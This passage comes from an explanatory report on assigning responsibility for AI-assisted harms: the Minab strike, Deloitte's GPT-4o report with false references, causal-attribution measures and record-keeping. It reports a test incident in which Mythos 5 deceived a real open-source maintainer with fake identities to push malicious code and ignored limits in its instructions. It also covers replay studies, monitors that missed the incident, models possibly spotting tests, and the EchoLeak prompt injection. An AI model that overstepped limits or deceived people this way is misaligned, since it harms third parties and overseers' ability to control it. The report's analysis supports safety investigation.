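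These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong label in the database and left it there for years, and an error like that can be enough to cause a disaster without modern AI, as when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of outdated maps. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and people might have used some of that time to check a recent photograph.

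CNN's reporting weakens the excuse of misplaced trust in the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is unclear whether that platform was Maven. Either way, commanders who ignored a warning about old data cannot blame the software for failing to warn them, though officers lower down may never have seen the warning.

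### What the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic have said

| Party | Public position | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | The strike is still under investigation | The findings, and who approved the target despite the warnings |
| Palantir | It is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and no evidence shows that its software was at fault | What it told users Maven would check |
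| Anthropic | It does not know exactly how the military used its models; a human makes the final decision | Whether Claude processed anything about the school |

The Pentagon's silence is the largest obstacle to tracing blame. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation report in April, and Central Command has held it since. A standard intelligence review of the strike had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike, while a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. President Trump first blamed Iran, and later doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

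In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publishing the findings until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. After an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its actions in less than a month.

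Palantir's defence resembles the one FAST used in Michigan, except that it rests on the customer's data rather than the customer's rules. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That is a good defence against blame for the wrong label. It is less convincing on whether Maven should have drawn attention to old records, because Palantir added features after the strike that re-examine the intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The additions suggest that Palantir could have built these features earlier, though they do not prove it was at fault for leaving them out.

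The Pentagon could also have asked for these features. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request them in AI tools and so don't get them. An investigator would want to know what the Pentagon ordered, and whether anyone at Palantir knew that users were relying on a check that did not exist.

### What a model provider can know

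Claude's role in the strike has not been established, and published descriptions of what it does in Maven conflict. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets. These descriptions are general, and none shows what, if anything, Claude did with the record on the school.

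Claude may not have been the only language model used in the campaign. The US government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had used xAI's model Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). So evidence that a language model had summarised the Minab file would not be enough to show that the model was Claude.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a June interview that the company had no access to this information, and that he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. That seems right if he meant the Minab strike. He may have meant only that military procedure requires human approval, but then he was relying on his customer's word.

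A human probably approved the target, since no report suggests that software launched the missiles. That doesn't settle much about fault, because an officer, like Maria's caseworker with eight minutes per file, can have the final say without the time or information to use it well. Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had more time than this for each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared fixed sites in advance. Still, Bloomberg's sources said the pace had reduced the time for further confirmation.

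Providers may not know how governments use their models, for two reasons. With an ordinary chatbot, the provider or supplier may have the text of a request on its servers but not know what the answer is for. A police researcher's question about Maccabi's last match in Britain would look the same as a football fan's. Inside a military system, the provider may not see the request at all. Cobbe and colleagues worry about providers that keep control of a service after selling it, but according to Amodei, Anthropic could not see how this customer was using its model.

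A provider that cannot see how its model is being used is less at fault for a particular error, since it could not have noticed an outdated record that it never saw. This is a weaker excuse for supplying the model in the first place, because the provider knows in advance that it will be unable to check. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Without access, the company would depend on the Pentagon, Palantir or a leak to learn that someone had broken those terms.

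Providers could demand reports on use as a condition of sale, but the government may be able to punish them for it. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's restrictions by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court. The law professor Rebecca Crootof considers private companies an inadequate check on military AI for reasons like this. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she points out that contractors usually have little incentive to understate what their products can do.

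Providers also probably should not see everything. Few people would want an AI company to read police intelligence or lists of military targets. It would probably be better if the agency or supplier kept records of how staff use the model and an independent inspector with security clearance could read them.

### Deloitte's false references

In a 2025 Australian case, the supplier used the model and gave the agency the result. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, that summer.

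Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review of automated welfare penalties cited works that did not exist, some attributed to real scholars. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in Amato, the court case that helped to end Robodebt, an especially awkward mistake given the review's subject.

In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Both Deloitte and the department said that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

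Rudge was not persuaded. He said the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. This is a good objection to the passages that relied on those references, but a weaker one to findings that came from examining the computer system itself. However, a reader of the first version could not tell which parts Deloitte's experts had checked.

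Most of the fault here lies with Deloitte. The department had paid for expert work, and false references were a well-known weakness of language models by 2025. OpenAI had no part in deciding to put GPT-4o's output into a government report unchecked. The department made a smaller mistake by publishing the report without checking a few footnotes.

The roles of supplier and agency were not entirely separate, though. According to the corrected report, Deloitte had used the model under the department's own licence, on cloud services the department rented from Microsoft. The department may therefore have been able to find out about the AI use earlier than an ordinary client could.

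### How the three cases compare

| Condition | West Midlands Police | Minab | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known parties | Clear, once the force admitted using Copilot | The organisations are known; the part any language model played is not | Clear, once Deloitte disclosed the model |
| Usable records | Recordings of the group's meetings survive; the original notes of the Dutch meeting do not | Interviews and an internal report exist, but Central Command controls them | Anyone could check the footnotes |
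| Assigned duty | The commanders had to ensure accuracy, but the report bypassed the usual checks | Several agencies had to verify targets; nobody ensured that the 2019 note reached the planners | Deloitte had to deliver sound work |
| Enforceable remedy | Possible discipline, which would not compensate the fans | Very weak for the families | A partial refund to the department |

The Deloitte report was the easiest failure to attribute, mostly because an outsider could check the evidence without anyone's permission. The remedy was also simple because the customer, the department, was also the party that received poor work. A refund would have done little for a jobseeker who had lost benefits because of bad advice in the report.

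West Midlands Police kept enough records for the inspectors to reconstruct the decision, but not enough to establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. Nobody recorded the meeting with the Dutch, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The decisive evidence about the Copilot search came from a person willing to contradict the chief constable, and an inquiry can't rely on having such a witness.

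In the Minab case, the Pentagon probably has better records than either of the other two cases produced, but it is investigating itself and decides what to release. The families are unlikely to get a remedy from the companies because, according to Crootof, military contractors are protected from product liability. She adds that neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war.

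A UN fact-finding mission has concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Second-hand accounts differ on which crime the mission named. Torpey says it was an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes says it was an attack on a civilian object. Crootof notes that even a conviction would not guarantee the families compensation.

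## Working out how much each party contributed

Most of the failures described so far needed several things to go wrong at once. The Dutch risk model, for example, could pick out a family for a check, but a small mistake became a large debt only because of the all-or-nothing rule. Lawyers and philosophers have tests for deciding which of several failures caused a harm, and some measures put a number on each failure's contribution. Investigators can also rerun a language model on the same situation with one condition changed and see whether it still goes wrong, which was never possible with officials.

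### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test, which came up in Cahoo, asks whether the harm would have happened without one party's act or omission. It works well when there is a single failure but badly for some combinations of failures.

Suppose Maria's benefits office has a two-part safeguard. The supplier's software should list every transfer it counted as income, and the caseworker should read the list. The supplier never built the list, and the caseworker, who never opens attachments, would not have read it. The model then counts loans from Maria's sister as income, and the office refuses her application. Once the model makes this error, either omission is enough for Maria to be refused the benefit.

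The model, the supplier and the caseworker all fail, but only the model's error passes the but-for test. The supplier did not build the list, and the caseworker would have ignored it anyway. Each of these two can truthfully say that doing their own part would have changed nothing, although together they disabled the safeguard.

Something like this probably happened to some people in Michigan, where the fraud questionnaire was unclear and badly delivered. A clearer form would not have helped someone who never received it, nor would better delivery have helped someone who read it and saw no reason to reply.

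The test also counts too many people as causes. Maria would have got her benefit if her sister had lent her nothing, or if the minister had set a higher income limit, but neither of them did anything wrong.

### Two ways to put numbers on causes

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a finer measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that an investigator would have to change, with the harm still happening, before the party's failure passes the but-for test. If no such set of changes exists, the degree is 0.

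The model's error passes the test without any changes, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. For the supplier, the investigator has to change one fact by imagining a caseworker who reads attachments. Maria still loses her benefit because there is no list, but with that change, building the list would have let her keep it. So k = 1 and the supplier's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the caseworker a degree of 1/2.

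For example, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

These degrees need not add up to 1 (in Maria's case they add up to 2), so they cannot serve directly as shares of a bill. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does add up to 1. To apply it here, start with everything working and introduce the failures one at a time. The failure that completes the harm gets the whole of it. Then average over every possible order. With three failures there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders:

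| Order of the failures | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Model, supplier, caseworker | Supplier |
| Model, caseworker, supplier | Caseworker |
| Supplier, model, caseworker | Model |
| Supplier, caseworker, model | Model |
| Caseworker, model, supplier | Model |
| Caseworker, supplier, model | Model |

The model's error completes the harm in four of the six orders in which the three contributions can be added, so its share is 2/3. The supplier and the caseworker each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6.

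| Failure | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's error | Passes | 1 | 2/3 |
| The supplier's omission | Fails | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The caseworker's omission | Fails | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The calculation leaves out each party's duties and knowledge, so the last column doesn't show who was at fault. Suppose the model provider had prominently warned customers that its model confuses loans with income and had told them to build a check. Most people would then blame the supplier far more than the provider, but the model's error would still score 2/3.

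The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides up the events. Suppose the manager's eight-minute limit would by itself have stopped the caseworker from reading the list, and the investigator counts this as a fourth failure. The model's error now completes the harm in every ordering except those where it comes first, so its share rises to 3/4 and the other three failures get 1/12 each. The supplier's share has halved even though the supplier did nothing differently, while the agency's total, for caseworker and manager together, is still 1/6.

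Chockler and Halpern distinguished blame from causation by defining a separate "degree of blame", which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations the party thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame is closer to fault than degree of responsibility is, but a supplier that never tested its software, and so expected no errors, would get a low degree of blame unless the investigator replaced what it believed with what it should have known.

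A more practical difficulty is that real investigators have to find out which combinations of failures cause harm, whereas Maria's case came with a rule that specified them exactly.

### A government test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a public agency that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had to work out how much each party had contributed to one of its own failures. In one test, a model had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute designed and ran the test, so there was no separate supplier between it and the model providers.

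UK AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, so the event would count as a near miss under many definitions.

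The report names causes on both sides. The last column below applies the but-for test to each.

| Factor | Who controlled it | Would the attempt have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursued its task persistently, to the point of deceiving people | Anthropic, through training | Probably not |
| Open internet access | The institute | No |
| Filters against dangerous cyber activity were off | The institute, as a trusted tester | Probably not for long |
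| A misconfigured prompt in some runs made the task look impossible within the rules | The institute | Sometimes: the model also overstepped with correct instructions |
| No monitoring built to watch the runs live | The institute | Probably, but it might have ended sooner |
| No instruction to leave outsiders alone | The institute | Unclear from the first report |

The comparison between models is good evidence that the model mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The other six models did so in one of their 79 runs, although the institute had enabled internet access in every run. Internet access was just as necessary, because no model could have reached a stranger without it.

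Scores would not settle how to divide responsibility between them. If the model's conduct, the internet access and the missing filters were each necessary, all three would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3. The institute would then bear two thirds of the total simply because it controlled two of the three factors. A careless tester with no filters to switch off would be assigned a smaller share.

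The institute's own explanation is more informative about fault. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, though it could have. The misconfigured prompts were also its mistake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that these prompts put the intended route off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. These attempts harmed nobody outside the test, but they suggest that Mythos 5 did not reliably respect limits in its instructions.

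### What happened when researchers replayed the incident

How to divide the blame depends partly on whether better information or clearer orders would have stopped the model. The institute's omission looks more important if a single sentence would have been enough, while Anthropic's training explains more if the model would have gone ahead regardless. On 23 October 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published replays relevant to this question.

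The institute's summary, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), accompanied a technical study. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

1. In a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
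2. They replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

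The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, and did so in all 25 replays with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Anthropic replayed the same run from several points. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points. When Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention a risk to real people, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent if the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic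 suggested a kind of "momentum" as the explanation.

These rates allow a graded version of the but-for test. If the attack happens with probability p in the original conditions and q after a change, the change prevents a fraction (p − q)/p of the attacks, assuming it never causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

| Change | Attack rate before | Attack rate after | Share of attacks averted |
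|---|---|---|---|
| Early on, the model's reasoning notes possible harm to real people (Anthropic) | 83% | 13% | 84% |
| Later, the record shows that the developers are real (Anthropic) | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| Just before submission, 16 added pieces of information (institute) | About 100% | 100% | About 0% |
| At the same point, an order not to attack as well (institute) | 100% | 12% | 88% |

The 84 per cent and 0 per cent results are compatible because the teams changed different things at different times. The institute added facts when the model was about to submit its code. Anthropic put a consideration into the model's reasoning before the attack began. Both found that information about real people made little difference at a late stage.

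Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find it concerning that the model sometimes attacked despite the order. But the 22 replays in which it did not attack also matter for dividing responsibility, because they suggest that an explicit ban would probably have prevented this attack. The missing instruction was therefore a more important cause than the first report could show. The evidence is thin, because with 25 replays the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The order also came at the crucial moment, and a general rule at the start of the task might have worked better or worse.

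Even if the missing instruction was an important cause, leaving it out was probably not a serious fault. The institute explained that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models trained to behave well, and a customer should not have to tell a model not to deceive strangers. Leaving internet access open and unmonitored is harder to excuse.

Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. If that had been a reasonable mistake, some blame would have shifted to whoever designed the confusing test, so the researchers checked the model's reasons. They found 15 types of bad argument, all supporting the same conclusion. In 90 per cent of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. This one-sidedness suggests that the goal of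 finishing the task was shaping the conclusion, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning", but they lack the training data to confirm it.

Some of the arguments stem from the institute's mistake. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that attacking the maintainer must therefore be part of it. The researchers rightly call this reasoning circular, but the prompt made it seem more plausible by ruling out the real solution.

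### Where the institute and Anthropic disagree

The two teams agree on most points. Both treat the conduct as a failure of the model as well as of the test, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they compared, and both found much lower rates in newer Anthropic models. Their agreement is reassuring, but less so than if they had worked independently, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Each team also had a stake in the result. The evaluation group METR is due to review the incident independently.

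Anthropic and the institute differ over why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic says improved training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. In the institute's wider set of simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

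How much blame Anthropic deserves depends partly on why the newer models did better in tests. If better training really fixed the problem within months, Anthropic could probably have prevented it, which makes releasing the earlier model look more careless. If the newer models only became better at spotting tests, nobody has yet shown that a fix was available.

Anthropic has publicly moved towards accepting more responsibility. In August it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

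### Anthropic's own test incidents

The same shift happened more clearly with four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic both provided the models and ran the tests, while an outside partner supplied the test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the main difference from the British case is that the models reached the internet by accident. The prompts told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment had left the connection open.

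In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had written that they were in a simulation. That explanation put much of the responsibility on the misconfigured environment. Anthropic withdrew it in September, when it published a longer assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

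Replays were a large part of the reason, and they gave different answers for different models:

- Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did in replays, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
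- An internal research model had stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. In most replays it carried on, so the good outcome was probably luck.

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The evidence was therefore clear enough for Mythos 5 to interpret correctly, but the model misread it while it had a task to finish.

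The misconfiguration still passes the but-for test in all four incidents, since Anthropic believes none would have happened in an isolated environment. The replays mainly change how much the misconfiguration excuses the model, which is very little for Mythos 5. For Opus 4.7, the instructions explain more of what happened. They never stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, though whoever wrote them could have done so in a sentence.

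### How far to trust the rates

A model's replay rate depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios based on the British incident and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 made such attempts in 60 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Mythos 5 did worse in both studies, but the two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ a hundredfold. The studies counted somewhat different actions, which may explain part of the gap.

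Simulation adds uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate is hard to interpret. As Bot Mutiny notes, Anthropic's October replays tested other models on a record that Mythos 5 had produced. Those models might never have reached the same situation on their own.

Changing one condition at a time also has the same weakness as the but-for test. If investigators replayed Maria's case with the supplier's list added, the outcome would be the same, because the caseworker would not read it. If they instead added a more careful caseworker, the outcome would still be the same, because there would be no list to read. They would have to change both together to see that the safeguard mattered. Testing every combination of three conditions takes 8 sets of replays, and testing every combination of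 ten takes 1,024, so investigators normally have to choose the combinations they think are likely to matter.

### Using replay on public decisions

Replaying a benefits decision should be easier than replaying a cyberattack, because summarising a bank statement takes one step and has a correct answer. Suppose investigators run Maria's bank statement through the software 100 times and it counts the loans as income in 90. They then add a sentence to the supplier's instructions telling the model to exclude loans, and the errors fall to 9. The added sentence prevents 90 per cent of the errors, calculated as (90 − 9)/90. Next they restore the original instructions and switch to another provider's model, which makes the error 85 times. The supplier's instructions would then explain the errors much better than the provider's model would.

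Rerunning the system to work out each party's contribution is only possible if someone kept the exact inputs, instructions and model version, and often nobody did. For example, Copilot's answer about the football match is missing from the public record. Older systems such as MiDAS are simpler to test because their fixed rules give the same result every time, so one rerun is enough.

Investigators cannot rerun a human decision exactly, but for routine work they can approximate it by giving Maria's file to 50 other caseworkers, half with eight minutes and half with twenty, and counting how many notice the loans. That would also help to show whether the original caseworker was careless or the time limit made the mistake likely. This method would not work for the Cabinet submission on Robodebt, where a few people made a single decision and what they knew is disputed.

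### Finding the faulty step automatically

Replay is most useful when investigators already know roughly where things went wrong. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and many newer systems divide a task among several AI agents that pass work to each other. An early mistake by one agent may cause visible damage only much later, in another agent's work.

Researchers have therefore tried to get language models to find the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark. They collected records of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one where correcting the agent's action would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the but-for test to each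 step in a log, so it has the same trouble when two mistakes are each enough to ruin the task.

Researchers tried having a language model find the error by reading the whole record at once, by going through it step by step, and by repeatedly halving it. At best, these methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

Later work improved on this by making the model reason explicitly about causes. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a language model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a minimal correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. Unlike a replay, this method doesn't actually run the corrected version. It identified the step that caused the failure in about 47 per cent of cases from the automatically built systems in Who&When and 29 per cent of cases from the more complex hand-built ones. These figures are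 more than a year old, and today's best methods are probably considerably more accurate because models have improved so much.

Automated search is already useful for the easier task of finding incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

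However, persuasive reasoning can fool an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that nothing was real was so convincing. An investigator who relied on such a tool could blame the test environment for the same reason Anthropic did in July.

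## The records an investigator needs and who holds them

To rerun the process that led to Maria's refusal, an investigator would need her bank statement, the supplier's instructions and the exact version of the model that wrote the summary. Three organisations hold these records, and each may delete its part for its own reasons. The table lists the main records for a system like the one used in her case. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has counted how often each record is lost.

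| Holder | Record | What it proves | How it usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model version | Which model produced the output, so that someone can rerun it | The supplier asks for the newest version and nobody notes which one that was |
| Model provider | Training and change records | Whether an update introduced the error | The provider treats them as trade secrets |
| Model provider | Filter settings | Whether a safety filter blocked or altered something | New settings overwrite the old ones |
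| Supplier | System prompt | What the software told the model to count as income | The next release overwrites it |
| Supplier | Retrieved documents | What information the model had | The supplier saves only a link, and the document changes |
| Supplier | Tool calls | What the system looked up or did, and which steps failed | The supplier deletes old logs to save storage |
| Supplier | Test results | Whether the supplier knew of the error before launch | The contract gives the agency no right to see them |
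| Agency | User input | What the caseworker uploaded or asked | It stays in a chat window that nobody saves |
| Agency | Output shown | What the caseworker saw before deciding | The agency files only the final letter |
| Agency | Edits | Whether a person changed the output | The new text replaces the old |
| Agency | Final decision | Who decided, when and for what stated reason | It usually survives, but without the time spent on it |

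The output shown to the caseworker is probably the most valuable of these records for Maria, because it would settle whether the figure of 1,550 came from the software or from a typing mistake. An investigator would need the system prompt to work out why the software counted the loans. The test results matter more for judging fault, since the same error looks much worse if the supplier had already seen it.

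Even complete records are of little use if nobody can match them up. Suppose the benefits office produces 5,000 summaries in an eight-hour day, or about ten a minute, and the provider's log lists only the customer and the approximate time. Nobody could tell which entry was Maria's unless all three organisations had stored the same request number. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping timestamps and identifiers for the session, the model and each component alongside the logs.

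Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of the organisational context, such as who approved a system and which risks they accepted. In Robodebt these records mattered more than any software log, because successive drafts showed when the legal warning disappeared.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the error

A language model can give different answers to the same request. It normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the likeliest word, but even then the output can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally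 likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

Investigators can address this by rerunning the request many times, but rare errors take a lot of reruns to detect. If the software makes a certain mistake 1 per cent of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 100 reruns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 300 reruns, it is still about 5 per cent. So if a supplier reruns Maria's file ten times and gets the right income every time, that is very weak evidence that the software didn't make the mistake originally. Reruns also show only what a system tends to do, so they can't replace a saved copy of what it did that day.

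Providers also change their models. Many offer dated versions that stay fixed, plus a general name that always points to the newest version. A supplier that uses the general name may get a different model without changing anything itself.

Even a provider with all the records can struggle to explain what a change did. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial alone. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI traced to a change in the system prompt. A log of changes makes a problem like Grok's easy to find and narrows down the possible causes of one like GPT-4o's.

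Once a provider retires a model, customers can no longer run it, though the provider may still have a copy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An investigator would still need the old filters and instructions, and permission to use them.

### Records that nobody keeps

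Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored requests and answers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days is short for a benefits dispute. If Maria's letter takes a week to arrive and she spends four weeks collecting proof of the loans, the provider will have deleted its copy before she complains.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some approved customers agreements under which they store nothing unless the law requires it. A benefits office has good reason to want one, because its requests contain people's bank statements. If the office assumes that someone else has a copy of the requests, the agreement does a lot of damage to a later investigation, which the office can mostly avoid by keeping its own copy.

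On a classified network, the provider may never have had a copy of the records. The agency under investigation may then hold every useful record, as in the Minab case.

The most common gap in the records probably occurs when staff use a chatbot in a browser. The agency's files may then contain only a pasted sentence, as with the West Ham match. Giving staff an approved chatbot that automatically saves each conversation under the case number would be better than a ban, which would probably push some of this use onto personal phones.

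Organizations that keep logs may not be able to find them. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. Public agencies may well have the same problem.

### What an inquiry into an AI agent needs

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser, an email account or a database, so it can go wrong in more ways than a program that only writes a summary. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in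 what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The word "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

To tell these causes apart, they recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning |
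| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, harmless settings such as temperature | Training details, test results, a log of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| Tools | Which tools and versions the agent had, and what they allowed it to do | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, and how the agent got access |

EchoLeak was a security hole in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the hole, but the public accounts don't show exactly why the attack worked. Copilot may have failed to identify the instructions as coming from a stranger, or it may have identified them correctly and followed them anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes, and Copilot's activity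 logs and written reasoning could help investigators tell which one occurred.

A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Anthropic had this problem when it had to withdraw its first explanation of its own test incidents.

Keeping everything on this list would be excessive for simple tools. For a one-step summary like Maria's, the input, the output, the system prompt and the model version would probably be enough. The full list makes more sense for an agent that searches several databases and then suspends someone's payments.

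### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives the name "provider" to whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, so in Maria's case the supplier is a provider too. The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Three articles contain the main duties:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the events must help people to spot risks and substantial changes and to monitor how the system is working.
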